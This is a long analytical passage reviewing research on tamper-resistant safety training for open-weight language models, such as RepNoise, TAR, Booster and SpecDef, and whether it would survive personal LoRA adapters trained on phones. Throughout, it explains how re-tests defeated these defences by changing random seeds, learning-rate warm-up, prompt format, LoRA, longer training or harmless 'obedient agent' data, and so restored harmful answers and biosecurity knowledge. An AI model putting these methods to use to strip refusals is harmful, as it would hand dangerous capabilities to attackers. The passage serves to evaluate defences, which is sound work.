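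How much the false alarms matter depends on what the phone does with a flagged adapter. Sending all 218,600 to human reviewers would be expensive and would defeat the purpose of keeping them private. A more practical option is to run a second automatic test on every adapter that fails the weight check, such as testing its responses to a set of harmful prompts. If the second test had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first test's, false alarms in the combined case would fall from 199,600 to about 4,000, and 82% of the remaining flags would be correct. The number of undetected unsafe adapters would rise from 1,000 to 1,950. Weight tests and behavioral tests measure different things, so their errors may well be fairly independent, but nobody has measured this on personal adapters.

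Whether hardening or inspection does better in the example also depends on the invented numbers. At the best detection rate that Egler and colleagues found, 56.2% with 1% false alarms, inspection alone would miss 43,800 unsafe adapters, more than twice the 20,000 that hardening alone leaves. Their attacks were unusually hard to detect, though, and the assumption that hardening prevents four out of five failures may be just as inaccurate.

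## Whether the protection survives small changes in training

The number of failures that hardening prevents is hard to measure because it can change with training details that seem unimportant. In a re-test of RepNoise and TAR published in December 2024, Qi and colleagues found that running the same attack a few more times was sometimes enough to defeat either method.

### The design of the re-test

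An attacker with a model's weights can delete some of them, edit them directly or train the model for far longer than the developer expected. Neither team had claimed to stop all of this, so Qi and colleagues attacked the models only by fine-tuning them, and mostly in ways that each team had claimed to stop. They used the hardened models that the two teams had released, which ruled out mistakes in reproducing the hardening. They also asked both teams to check the new test code.

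The RepNoise tests repeated the original attacks at the same three learning rates. The attacks on TAR's biosecurity model ran for 1,000 steps, well within the 5,000 that the first version of the TAR paper claimed the model could withstand. The refusal version of TAR was not tested because its reported benefit was so small.

### Repeating the same attack

The original RepNoise test code always used the same order of examples and chose the model's most likely next token, so repeating an attack gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples, left everything else as it was, and ran each attack five times with different random seeds.

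Training without shuffling the data reproduced the published results, so the original figures were accurate for that one data order. With shuffling, the worst of the five runs at the two higher learning rates left the RepNoise model almost as harmful as the undefended one.

They repeated three of the original attacks on TAR in the same way. Two had reportedly failed completely, and the third had raised accuracy on the biosecurity questions to about 45%. With five seeds, the best run of each attack reached more than 60%, close to the model's score of roughly 70% before hardening.

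The TAR code was supposed to shuffle the examples, but a software library was overriding the random seed with a default one. Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed the fault and found that it had also affected the hardening. Their test attacks presented the examples in orders already used in the simulated attacks, so the tests were easier than they looked. The differences between runs beyond 500 steps appeared only after they corrected this.

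### If one seed in five fails

Suppose that a hardened model loses its protection with one random seed in five. The figure is invented, because five runs per attack are too few to give a reliable failure rate. If p is the chance of failure in one run and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.2, an attacker who tries five seeds has a 67% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8⁵), which is enough because the attacker can keep the best result. Ten seeds raise the chance to 89%. Each run of the larger RepNoise attack takes 26 minutes, so five runs take a little over two hours.

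Ordinary users don't search for a seed that defeats the protection, but with so many users, some would get one by chance. If a million users' training resembled the attack, about 200,000 would lose the protection, most without noticing. Very few people's messages resemble a collection of harmful answers, though. If one user in a thousand had such data, about 200 in a million would lose the protection.

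Each retraining is another chance for a user's adapter to become unsafe. Even a phone that starts from a blank adapter every night trains on its examples in a new order each time. In this example, 67% of the affected users would have an unsafe adapter within five nights. Fixing the random seed in the phone's software wouldn't solve the problem, because each user's examples are different.

Five runs are also too few to show that a defense is reliable. Even if none fails, the true failure rate could be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that it is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. At 26 minutes each, these would take 54 days on the original hardware, or less on several machines at once. A phone maker could do this, but the result would apply only to the data and settings tested.

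### A standard training program

Qi and colleagues next replaced both teams' attack code with the standard fine-tuning program from Hugging Face, which many developers have used and improved. The attacks on RepNoise became more consistent, and the hardened model was as vulnerable as the undefended one. The attacks on TAR also became more stable and generally more successful.

A bug in the original RepNoise code may explain part of the difference. When a program trains a model on several texts at once, it adds filler tokens to the shorter ones so that all have the same length. The original code included these tokens and the questions when it measured the model's error, so the attack partly trained the model to predict filler. The replacement code measured the error only on the harmful answers. Such a bug is easy to overlook when testing a defense because it makes the defense look better.

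They also found that 75.3% of the test items in the RepNoise evaluation appeared in the data used for the hardening and the attacks. The RepNoise team had taken its test questions from a separate part of BeaverTails, so they should have been new to the model. It isn't clear whether the overlap helped the defense or the attack, since both had trained on the repeated items.

To test whether the overlap mattered, Qi and colleagues put together 4,986 harmful examples that RepNoise had not trained on, and 699 test questions that were in neither set. They attacked with 1,000 of the examples and then with all of them. RepNoise made no significant difference in either attack, although the original paper had reported good protection in a similar test.

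The results from the standard program are more relevant to personal adapters, because a phone maker wants training to work well for its users and would presumably use a well-tested program too.

### The learning-rate schedule

Many training programs start with a very low learning rate, raise it over the first steps in a phase called warm-up, and lower it later. One of the original attacks on TAR had a short warm-up followed by a constant rate. Qi and colleagues made the warm-up longer and let the rate decline afterward. The original attack sometimes failed, but the new one recovered most of the biosecurity accuracy every time.

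To find out why, they looked at the model's error at each step. With the original schedules, the error jumped during the first few steps, when the gradients were extremely large. They suspect that these gradients changed the weights so much that the model broke. With the new schedule, the jump mostly disappeared and the error fell smoothly toward zero.

A simple example shows how the size of the steps can decide the outcome. Take a model with a single weight w and an error of ½cw², which is lowest when w is zero. The gradient is cw, so one step with learning rate η changes w to

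(1 − ηc)w

If c is 100 and η is 0.03, each step multiplies w by −2, and training moves further from the best value. If η is 0.005, each step halves w, and training quickly succeeds. In a large model, the steepness changes during training, so a program can take small steps through the steep part and larger ones afterward.

If this diagnosis is right, further training can still recover the hazardous knowledge, and TAR only makes that training difficult to start. Another result supports this. With some settings and seeds, training the biosecurity model on biology text also restored its scores on the chemistry and cybersecurity questions. Biology text teaches very little about hacking, so the model had probably kept what it knew about hacking.

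Tamirisa and colleagues interpret the same high error as the intended effect of the hardening. In one of their attacks, the model gave almost equal probability to every possible token for about the first 200 steps, as it had been trained to do. The two explanations are compatible, because a model that has just broken might also produce nearly random output. But Qi and colleagues' diagnosis also explains why a gentler start defeats the protection.

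This explanation is worrying for a phone maker. Warm-up is a common way to keep training stable, and an engineer could easily include it without thinking about safety. If the protection depends on unstable training, warm-up would weaken it.

### The prompt format

The fourth change affected only how the researchers tested the model. The standard test presents each WMDP question as plain text and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D. On this test, the first released version of TAR scored close to 25%, the score expected from random guessing.

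Qi and colleagues then put the same questions in the format that Llama-3 uses for conversations. The model now tended to answer in sentences, so they had GPT-4o, and separately human readers, identify which option it had chosen. Accuracy rose above 45%. When they instead kept the plain format and added only the marker that normally opens a text, accuracy rose from 24.0% to 39.8%. Nobody had retrained the model, so it must still have had much of the knowledge it had seemed to lack in the first test.

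Tamirisa and colleagues traced the weakness to their training data. The harmless text meant to preserve the model's other abilities contained a significant amount of the material they wanted to suppress, so they removed that material and trained a new version with the same method. Qi and colleagues used this second version for the attacks described above. Its accuracy stayed near 25% in both formats, but it became worse at answering harmless biology questions.

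The repair worked, and the mistake is easy to avoid. People talk to a phone assistant in the conversation format, so a developer should also test the model in that format.

### Averages and the LoRA attacks

Qi and colleagues also confirmed TAR's weakness to LoRA. They repeated an attack that differed from one of the others only in training a LoRA adapter instead of all the weights, and it largely removed the protection.

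This failure was easy to miss because the main table in the first TAR paper gave only the average over all 28 attacks, and just two of them used LoRA. Twenty of the 28 were variations of fine-tuning on the same biology data. In an invented example, if 26 attacks left accuracy at 27% and two LoRA attacks restored it to 70%, the average would be 30%, which looks like a nearly complete success. If half of the attacks had used LoRA, the average would be 48.5%, even though the model and the effect of each kind of attack were the same.

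Nearly all training on phones would use LoRA, so the two LoRA attacks, which made up 7% of the test, are the most informative for personal adapters. But both used hazardous biology text for training, so they don't show that an ordinary adapter will restore knowledge of weapons.

In the revised paper, Tamirisa and colleagues average each attack's results over three seeds, which can also hide failures. If one seed restores accuracy to 65% and the other two leave it at 28%, the average is about 40%. Qi and colleagues recommend reporting the worst result over several seeds, because the attacker, not the developer, chooses the seed.

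*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports both the worst case and the average over malicious attacks for each of 21 open models. The worst case shows how much damage an attacker can do, and the average gives some idea of how long the attacker might have to search.

A phone maker needs a different average, in which each kind of training counts in proportion to the number of people who do it. LoRA would then get almost all the weight, and long training on biology text almost none. The result would estimate the share of users who lose the protection. Calculating it requires some knowledge of what people train on, which a developer who leaves adapters private doesn't have.

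### Does hardening still raise the attacker's costs?

Defenders of hardening can argue that a breakable safeguard is still useful if it forces attackers to use more resources, and Qi and colleagues agree that such methods may do this in some cases. In the re-test, however, the attacks needed little extra computation. The attack with the new learning-rate schedule needed about as much as the original one, and trying five seeds takes at most five times as much as trying one.

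Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured this more directly in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. Rosati was also the first author of the RepNoise paper. The team trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to recover biosecurity knowledge, using five learning rates and three seeds for each, and counted the steps until accuracy passed 60%. For comparison, the table also includes ELM, a method that removes knowledge from a model but adds no special protection against retraining.

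| Learning rate, as a multiple of the lowest | No defense | ELM | RepNoise | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93 | 120 | over 500 | over 500 |
| 5 | 30 | 33 | 40 | 126 |
| 8 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 76 |
| 10 | 20 | 23 | 30 | 66 |
| 30 | 10 | 20 | 33 | 66 |

TAR worked well at the lowest rate. Accuracy was only 30.7% when training ended after about 500 steps, compared with 46.8% for RepNoise. Both defenses failed at every higher rate. TAR made the attack three to seven times longer than on the undefended model, while RepNoise added 10 to 23 steps.

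The comparison with the undefended model somewhat exaggerates the benefit, because that model started at 48.2% and had less ground to recover. ELM is a fairer comparison because it started at 20.4%, below TAR's 29.0%. TAR still took roughly three times as many steps as ELM, so training against simulated attacks does seem to slow real ones. RepNoise was at a disadvantage because it was designed to protect refusals, but Rosati and colleagues report that both methods also fail against training on harmful answers.

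The reply is therefore correct that TAR makes an attack require more training, but the increase is tiny. An attacker who can run 20 steps can almost certainly run 66. The phone study by Geyko and colleagues also used a learning rate within the range where TAR failed, and most of its runs were longer than 66 steps. Those runs used LoRA and film tags, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a delay this short would give little protection if a user's data did resemble the attack.

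Rosati and colleagues also tested their own defense, SpecDef, which makes the model's error change so steeply that training at ordinary learning rates breaks the model. It stopped the attack at all five learning rates, but it slows training on any data, so training a personal adapter would presumably fail too. They also proved that a skilled enough attacker can undo such protection by adding layers to the model, and that the work required grows only in proportion to the number of layers. They think slowing down training is still worthwhile against accidental misuse, which is the more common danger with personal adapters.

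### Can developers patch the gaps?

The other reply is that developers can fix specific weaknesses once they know about them. Tamirisa and colleagues did this for the contaminated data and the mixed attack that had broken earlier versions of TAR, and they expect it to work for LoRA too.

Patches can't reach copies of a model that people have already downloaded, and the number of possible attacks is enormous. Hossain and colleagues searched 40 combinations of settings for each attack on each model. They counted an attack only if it lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge by no more than 10%, so that breaking the model didn't count as a success. On their harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, all 21 models reached at least 0.74. The released TAR model's highest harmfulness score was 0.12 lower than that of the model without TAR, but its general-knowledge score before any attack was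 only 18%, compared with about 45% for the model without TAR.

They also tuned two defenses, another version of TAR and a second hardening method called Booster, to work as well as possible against LoRA training. Tuning hardly helped against a strong LoRA attack, and harmfulness stayed at 0.82 or above on all three models.

The results were better against a weaker attack, which had at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful examples. Tuning the defenses reduced harmfulness from 0.39 to 0.22 for TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For Booster, harmfulness fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. These scores are fairly reliable because Hossain and colleagues searched for the best attack settings again after tuning each defense.

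The weaker attack is much closer to what might happen on a phone, where the training is short, uses LoRA and includes at most a few harmful examples. So this result is probably the best evidence in favor of hardening for personal adapters. It also suggests that developers should design the defense for the training that phones do, instead of adapting one designed for attacks that change every weight.

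A phone maker can use its own software's settings in its simulated attacks and tests, so it would control three of the four changes that defeated RepNoise or TAR in the re-test. It still couldn't control the order or content of the examples, and it would need thousands of test runs on varied data to find out how often the protection fails. Patches designed for one phone's software would also do little to stop people who train a model on their own computers, because they can choose every setting.

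## Whether newer defences survive longer training

RepNoise and TAR appeared in 2024, and researchers have published many more hardening methods since. Qi and colleagues broke RepNoise and TAR by changing the seed, the training program or the learning-rate schedule. A developer could hope to fix each of those weaknesses, but someone who holds the weights can also keep the same settings and train for longer. Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen hardening methods, twelve of them published since 2025, and tested six against longer training.

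### Anchoring and self-destruction

An attacker wants a model that answers harmful requests and is still capable enough to give useful answers. A defence can try to prevent either. Anchoring is meant to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. Self-destruction lets the model learn it but makes its general ability collapse as it learns.

Twelve of the fifteen methods are anchoring methods, including RepNoise and TAR. The "self-destructing models" of Henderson and colleagues count as anchoring here despite their name, because their training keeps the attacker's error high but isn't designed to ruin the model's other abilities.

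Self-destruction makes some sense for a model that strangers download, but on a phone it would leave an owner with a broken assistant if their messages happened to resemble harmful data.

### Four pictures of the attacker

Zloczower and colleagues also compare the losses that the methods minimize during hardening. All fifteen build on ordinary safety training:

L_align(θ) = L_s(θ) + L_c(θ)

L_s is the error on refusals of harmful requests, and L_c is the error on ordinary tasks. A developer who left out L_c would release a useless model. L_h is the error on harmful answers, which an attacker tries to reduce. The methods differ in what else they do, and the survey reduces these differences to four templates.

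One template makes safety training robust to small disturbances:

max over δ in Δ of L_align(θ + δ) + λL_c(θ)

Here δ is a disturbance to the weights or activations, and Δ is the set of disturbances that the developer prepares for. The program searches for the most damaging one and trains the model to behave well despite it. Vaccine, for example, disturbs the activations in every layer while the model is being trained to refuse. LoX gets a similar effect without any further training by amplifying the strongest directions of the weight change that safety training produced.

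RepNoise belongs to a template that removes harmful information:

L_align(θ) − βL_h(θ) + αR_purge(θ; D_h)

The term R_purge measures how much usable structure remains in the model's activations on the harmful data D_h. In RepNoise, R_purge is the distance between those activations and random noise.

TAR belongs to the look-ahead template, which simulates an attack and penalizes the result:

L_align(θ) + λR(θ′), where θ′ = SimAttack(θ; D_h)

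TAR simulates 64 steps. Booster, a newer and cheaper method, simulates one and penalizes the resulting drop in harmful error. If g is the gradient of L_h and the step has a fixed length η, the drop is

L_h(θ) − L_h(θ − ηg/‖g‖) ≈ η‖g‖

so Booster in effect flattens the harmful loss around the released weights, which leaves the attacker with little slope to follow. The same template can also produce self-destruction. CTRAP simulates one harmful step and then trains the resulting model to answer ordinary conversation with a fixed error token.

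The last template ties harmful learning to the loss of other abilities, using harmful data D_h and ordinary data D_c:

L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ; D_h, D_c)

SEAM does this by training the gradients of L_h and L_c, written g_h and g_c, to point in opposite directions. A harmful training step then changes the error on ordinary tasks by about

L_c(θ − ηg_h) − L_c(θ) ≈ −η(g_c · g_h)

which is positive when the two gradients are opposed. Each step toward harmful answers makes the model a little worse at everything else. SDD aims at the same result through its data, by pairing harmful questions with fluent answers about something unrelated.

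The survey's sorting of defences is loose in places. Its table lists AntiDote, which trains against generated LoRA weights, among the methods that resist small disturbances, but its text also describes AntiDote as a look-ahead defence. The main argument doesn't depend on which category AntiDote belongs to.

### Where the protection ends

Each template defends against a limited attacker. The developer chooses the set Δ of weight changes to defend against, or the length of the simulated attack, or shapes the representations and gradients of the released model, which nothing prevents further training from changing. Suppose Δ contains every weight change up to size ρ, and each training step moves the weights by at most s. An attacker needs at least ρ/s steps to leave the protected region, but outside it the hardening guarantees nothing. SEAM has a similar limit because it sets the angle between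 two gradients near the released weights, and both gradients may be quite different after a thousand steps.

A developer could prepare for a larger region or a longer attack, but the attacker decides how long to train once the developer has finished. Zloczower and colleagues therefore argue that a durable defence has to work well beyond the budget its designers used.

This is an argument that the protection isn't guaranteed to hold, which is weaker than showing that it fails. Hardening might still carry over to longer attacks, as meta-learning carried over to longer training in experiments by Finn and colleagues, but only a test can settle whether it does.

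### Training for 3,375 steps

Zloczower and colleagues applied six defences (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) to each of four chat models with seven or eight billion weights. They then trained rank-16 LoRA adapters on 9,000 harmful questions with compliant answers from BeaverTails, going through the data three times with eight examples per step, for a total of 3,375 steps. They repeated each attack at three learning rates, which gave 72 runs on defended models and 12 on undefended ones.

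They paused each run at 21 points to measure harmfulness and capability. For harmfulness, a separate model graded the answers to 1,000 new harmful questions from 0 to 1 by how useful each was for the request. Capability was the average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests with 600 questions in total.

In all 72 defended runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one at 0.528. After three passes, it made practically no difference which defence the developer had used, or whether they had used any.

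The count of 72 out of 72 is less informative than the average, because any increase counts, and the smallest was only 0.022. Individual runs at the highest learning rate varied a good deal:

| Defense and model | Harmfulness | Capability, release → end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.013 → 0.393 | 0.451 → 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr-7B | 0.028 → 0.521 | 0.574 → 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3-8B | peak 0.363, end 0.241 | 0.455 → 0.255 |
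| VAA on Zephyr-7B | never above 0.069 | 0.425 → 0.378 |

The Vaccine run is about as good a result as an attacker could want, since the model became both harmful and more capable. The CTRAP run is a poor result for self-destruction, because the attack should have wrecked the model but reduced its capability by only about seven points.

The one clear success is VAA on Zephyr, where it kept harmfulness low at all three learning rates. VAA gives extra weight to the safety examples that a model forgets most easily. But the hardened model started with a capability of 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the original. Most of the questions have four options, so guessing alone would score about 0.25. Hardening therefore removed more than half of the model's margin over guessing before anyone attacked it. The result also didn't hold elsewhere. On Qwen3-8B, harmfulness rose, then fell again as the model's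 capability dropped to roughly the level of guessing.

The defences often failed without longer training. In most of the defended runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, after about as much training as in the undefended model, so the defence delayed it little, if at all.

The test has some gaps. Each run used a single seed, and Qi and colleagues had shown how much the seed can matter, so the individual figures are uncertain even if the overall direction is not. The test covered one dataset and one kind of attack. The researchers used the same capability questions to choose the settings of four of the defences, and they had to adapt SAM-unlearning from a different task. They tested neither RepNoise nor TAR. Booster and CTRAP, which represent the look-ahead template, each simulate a single step, so the result is weak evidence about methods that simulate dozens. Training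 also stopped after three passes, and VAA might have failed on Zephyr in a fourth.

For personal adapters, the length of the attack is less extreme than it seems. In the phone study by Geyko and colleagues, training on the longest history takes 2,961 steps, and the learning rate of 0.00001 matches the lowest of the three used in the attack. Both studies trained LoRA adapters, but their data differed greatly, because all of the attacker's examples were harmful.

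### Safety by way of damage

Capability has to be part of any such test, because a model that can no longer write a sentence is safe in an uninteresting way. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, combine the two measures by multiplying them at each point t of an attack:

score(t) = safety(t) × capability(t)

Safety is the share of WMDP biosecurity questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. Both were measured every 100 steps during 500-step attacks, and the score was averaged over the whole attack. A defence that lasts 400 steps therefore scores higher than one that fails after 50, even if both models end up in the same state.

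Of eleven models, the one with TAR came last, with a score of 0.145 in the ranking. Its average safety was excellent at 0.917, but its average capability was 0.144. An undefended model of the same size, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scored 0.316. (TAR's designers started from the slightly older Llama-3, so the comparison isn't exact.)

Both of TAR's figures are suspicious. A safety of 0.917 means that the model answered about 8% of the biosecurity questions correctly, while guessing among four options would get 25%. Its accuracy on the general tests was also below 25%. The most likely explanation is that the model often failed to give a recognizable answer. Hossain and colleagues traced part of the TAR model's low score on a knowledge test before any attack to its failure to follow the required answer format.

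Researchers disagree about whether a collapse like this should count in a defense's favor. Rosati and colleagues count it as a success in their convergence experiments, and Tamirisa and colleagues hold the attacker responsible for the damage. Under a score that multiplies safety by capability, it is a failure. Counting it as a success is reasonable for open models, since nobody owes an attacker a working model, but on a phone, the person left with the broken model is usually a customer who did nothing wrong.

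### Searching for the best attack

Zloczower and colleagues kept the attack fixed and varied its length, while Hossain and colleagues, in TamperBench, searched for the attack that works best against each model. They used nine kinds of tampering. Six fine-tune the model on harmful data: one changes all the weights, one uses LoRA, one trains in other languages, and three are forms of "jailbreak-tuning", which builds the tricks of jailbreak prompts into the training examples. Two fine-tune the model on harmless data. The ninth disturbs the model's representations while it answers, without changing the weights.

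The search covered 40 combinations of settings for each kind of tampering on each of 21 models, for a total of 7,560 trials. It capped the loss of general knowledge, measured by a hard test called MMLU-Pro, at 10%. This cap matters because when the search selected only for harmfulness, full fine-tuning reduced Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

Even with the cap, worst-case harmfulness exceeded 0.74 for every model. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models, with average harmfulness of 0.84, followed by full fine-tuning at 0.82 and LoRA at 0.81. Training a small adapter was therefore almost as effective for an attacker as training the whole model. The larger models in a smaller trial were no safer. Harmful LoRA training brought Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the eight-billion-weight version.

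Five of the 21 were hardened versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that the defences' designers had released. Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences on three models each, using the settings from the original papers. With Booster, SDD and two others, average harmfulness ended within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Booster and SDD therefore did badly in two studies with different attack designs, which is unlikely to be bad luck. TAR lowered average harmfulness on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two models.

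The cap allows a loss of 10% from the hardened model's own score, so it can't exclude a model that hardening has already ruined. T-Vaccine and a method called CTRL reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09, which is no better than guessing on a test with up to ten options per question. Average harmfulness after the malicious attacks was still at least 0.70. The grader evidently still found specific and convincing answers in the output, but such a model seems unlikely to help anyone much.

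The best of 40 trials gives a higher figure than a typical attempt would. It is the right figure for estimating what a determined attacker can do, but it exaggerates the danger from anyone who trains once with default settings. Several of these defences were also designed against weaker attacks.

### What designers report and what outsiders find

Casper and colleagues describe the same pattern across the field. Designers often report that their methods resist training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers test the methods, the best last only several hundred training steps, and ordinary safety training and unlearning fail within dozens of steps.

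The two figures use different units, which is easy to miss, and Hossain and colleagues give both in steps when they repeat the comparison. At 32 examples per step, 10,000 examples take about 310 steps. A designer who reports resistance to 10,000 examples and an outsider who breaks the method after 310 steps could therefore be describing the same result. The difference in units may explain some of the gap.

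The gap between designers' claims and outsiders' results is only partly accidental. TAR's designers counted in steps and still reduced their claim from thousands of steps to hundreds. We should also expect a gap, because designers adjust a method until it withstands the attacks they have thought of, then publish, while an outsider starts with the finished model and looks for other attacks.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained on filtered data resist 10,000 steps of further training. Even that may not be much of an obstacle, since Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Step counts also don't measure resistance to tampering that needs no training. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports that safeguards designed for harmful fine-tuning remain brittle against such tampering.

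### Can a delay amount to prevention?

If current defenses only slow an attacker down, a better one might slow the attacker so much that nobody bothers. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, give this idea a precise form. Let f be the original model and g the locked one, and let C(f → p) be the cost of the cheapest way to train f to performance p on some task. The lock has strength κ if

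C(g → p) ≥ κ · C(f → p)

for every task and every p. The cost includes any search for good settings.

An attacker still need not spend more than it would cost to start over, either by training a similar model from scratch or by training one to imitate the locked model's output. With invented figures, if removing the original model's refusals costs $5 and building an imitation costs $1 million, a κ of 200,000 would be as good as prevention. TAR made attacks on biosecurity knowledge take three to seven times as many steps, which is a κ of three to seven if cost is proportional to steps. One successful attacker can also share the unlocked model with everyone else for free.

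Theory suggests that large delays are hard to keep. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati and colleagues start from a standard result about the best training methods that use only gradients. In the simplest case, such a method is sure to come within ε of the lowest possible error after about

√(2L‖θ₀ − θ*‖²/ε)

steps, where θ₀ is the released model, θ* is the harmful model the attacker wants, and L measures how sharply the loss curves. A defender could try to increase the distance between θ₀ and θ*, but a pretrained model is already close to the weights for most tasks. That leaves L. Making it 100 times larger multiplies the number of steps by ten.

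Their own defence, SpecDef, increases the curvature L by magnifying a few of the strongest patterns in some weight matrices and adding layers that cancel the effect on the output. Under fairly general assumptions, they prove that only changes to the weight matrices can increase the curvature without limit. An attacker can still undo such changes by replacing a matrix of strength M with a chain of k matrices, each of strength M^(1/k). For example, a strength of one million becomes 1,000 per matrix with two matrices, 100 with three and 10 with six.

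The defender gains very little by magnifying more. Rosati and colleagues tested this on a model with 360 million weights whose refusals disappeared within ten steps without protection. With every layer magnified 100,000 times, the attacker had to make the protected model about four times larger to train it again. With 100 times more magnification, the attacker had to make it only ten times larger, and a training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. Too little magnification can even help the attacker, because it enlarges the gradients without breaking training.

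A two-weight example from the later paper on information removal by Rosati and colleagues goes further, because training never succeeds at all. The model multiplies its input X by two weights, a and b, and the harmful answer is X itself. The attacker's loss is ½(ab − 1)², with these slopes:

slope for a: (ab − 1)b
slope for b: (ab − 1)a

If the developer releases the model with a and b both zero, both slopes are zero and gradient descent never moves. This is strong resistance in the full sense, for any number of steps. But an attacker can open the file and set b to 1. The output is still zero, so the model seems unchanged, and one step with a learning rate of 1 now sets a to 1 and recovers the harmful answer. The paper's general result is that if a guarantee rests on a property that survives such rewriting, it can cover no more steps than the attack needs from the easiest equivalent version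 of the model.

None of this applies to the software on a phone, which follows its normal procedure and never edits weights by hand or inserts layers. Rosati and colleagues still consider slower convergence useful for preventing accidents. An ordinary user's training also ends eventually, so a delay that outlasts all of the adapter's training amounts to prevention for that user.

For a long history, the delay would have to last a few thousand steps if the phone starts from a blank adapter each time, and far more if it keeps training the old one. TAR's delay was around a hundred steps or less at most learning rates. The delay would also have to be selective, so that the adapter learns film tags at the usual speed and harmful behavior slowly or not at all. The methods with the strongest delays aren't selective. SpecDef, for example, obstructs training on any data.

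The lock that Sakamoto and colleagues developed at Apple has the same drawback by design. They argue that hardening by optimization is self-defeating, because the defender has to use optimization to find weights that resist optimization. In a test on a small image classifier, they tried 29 penalty strengths and never reached weights that were much harder to train and still computed the same function, although such weights existed.

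Their method changes the model's architecture instead. A model can discard each layer's activations once the next layer has used them if it is only answering, but it has to store them during training. The method replaces one large part of every layer with a long chain of thin layers that has about as many weights and gives nearly the same output. If the activations have width d and the thin layers have rank r, the resources needed for straightforward fine-tuning grow at least in proportion to d/r, which is 64 for a width of 4,096 and a rank of 64. Sakamoto and colleagues tried several workarounds, including LoRA, but none made the requirement small again. They acknowledge that it also applies to people with harmless purposes. Phones have little spare memory, so an owner might be unable to train a personal adapter for such a model on one.

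## Whether ordinary personal training undoes the protection

Nearly every attack described so far trained the model on harmful answers or on text about weapons. Most owners of personal adapters aren't attacking the model, and their phones train the adapters on film ratings, messages and notes. The practical question is whether a hardened model still refuses dangerous requests after this training.

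### Harmless examples and RepNoise

Two teams tested RepNoise with harmless data and reached opposite conclusions. Qi and colleagues, who had already defeated it with harmful data, fine-tuned the released model on two sets of 100 harmless examples. One set contains no harmful instructions but teaches the model a new identity, the "absolutely obedient agent", through answers that open by agreeing to do what the user asked. The other set comes from Alpaca, a public collection of about 52,000 everyday instructions with answers. An automatic method selected the 100 examples whose representations were most like those of harmful examples.

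Training on these harmless examples largely restored the model's harmful answers. It took only about 50 steps, or 25 passes through the 100 examples in batches of up to 64, and used less than half the computation of the largest original attack. Qi and colleagues argue that RepNoise can't have removed the information behind harmful answers, because data containing none of that information could not have brought it back. This agrees with the probe results, in which the main version of RepNoise barely reduced the information a classifier could extract from the activations.

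Rosati and colleagues, who designed RepNoise, reported that its protection survives training on harmless data. They trained models on ten identity examples and, separately, on the full Alpaca dataset, then had GPT-4 grade the answers to harmful questions from 1 (harmless) to 5 (completely harmful).

| Training data | No defense, before → after | RepNoise, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Ten identity examples | 1.02 → 4.2 | 1.03 → 3.4 |
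| All of Alpaca | 1.02 → 1.68 | 1.16 → 2.13 |

These numbers support the conclusion poorly. The hardened model did better after the identity training, but 3.4 is still a high score. On Alpaca it did worse than the unhardened model, rising by 0.97 points instead of 0.66. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that 2.13 is far from a large increase. That is fair, but the result is odd for a defense. They also used different settings than for their main model, including a β of 4, so the two teams weren't testing quite the same thing.

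The paper's better evidence comes from its trainability tests, in which the model learned to turn descriptions of restaurants or video games into structured records. After this training, the model hardened with RepNoise had a harmfulness score, on a scale from 0 to 1, of at most 0.02 on four of the five tasks and 0.16 on the restaurant task. The unhardened model's scores stayed between 0.03 and 0.06, so this kind of training did little damage with or without RepNoise.

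Rosati and colleagues then attacked the same models with 1,000 harmful examples. The unhardened model reached 0.55 to 0.75, compared with 0.47 when it had no harmless training first. RepNoise stayed at 0.08 or below after harmless training on four tasks but reached 0.27 after training on news, compared with 0.08 with no harmless training. Harmless training can therefore weaken the protection without visible effect until the model is trained on harmful data. On a phone that trains for months, harmful data could easily follow harmless data.

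Which result applies to a personal adapter depends on what the adapter learns. Film tagging resembles filling in structured records, since the answers are short and have a fixed form. An adapter that learns to write in its owner's voice is closer to Alpaca. Qi and colleagues chose their 100 Alpaca examples for the damage they do, and an ordinary history would contain few like them. If a person's 405 records resembled a random sample of Alpaca, they would include fewer than one of the 100 on average. The identity examples are more worrying, because a phone that trains an adapter on the replies its owner liked best could unintentionally teach it to agree first.

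### Harmless text and TAR

Qi and colleagues also trained TAR's biosecurity model on text that its designers had classed as harmless and used to preserve the model's other abilities. The run took 1,000 steps of 64 examples each, with a long warm-up and a declining learning rate. Accuracy on the biosecurity questions largely recovered with both the original attack code and the standard program. With some settings and seeds, the chemistry and cybersecurity scores also recovered.

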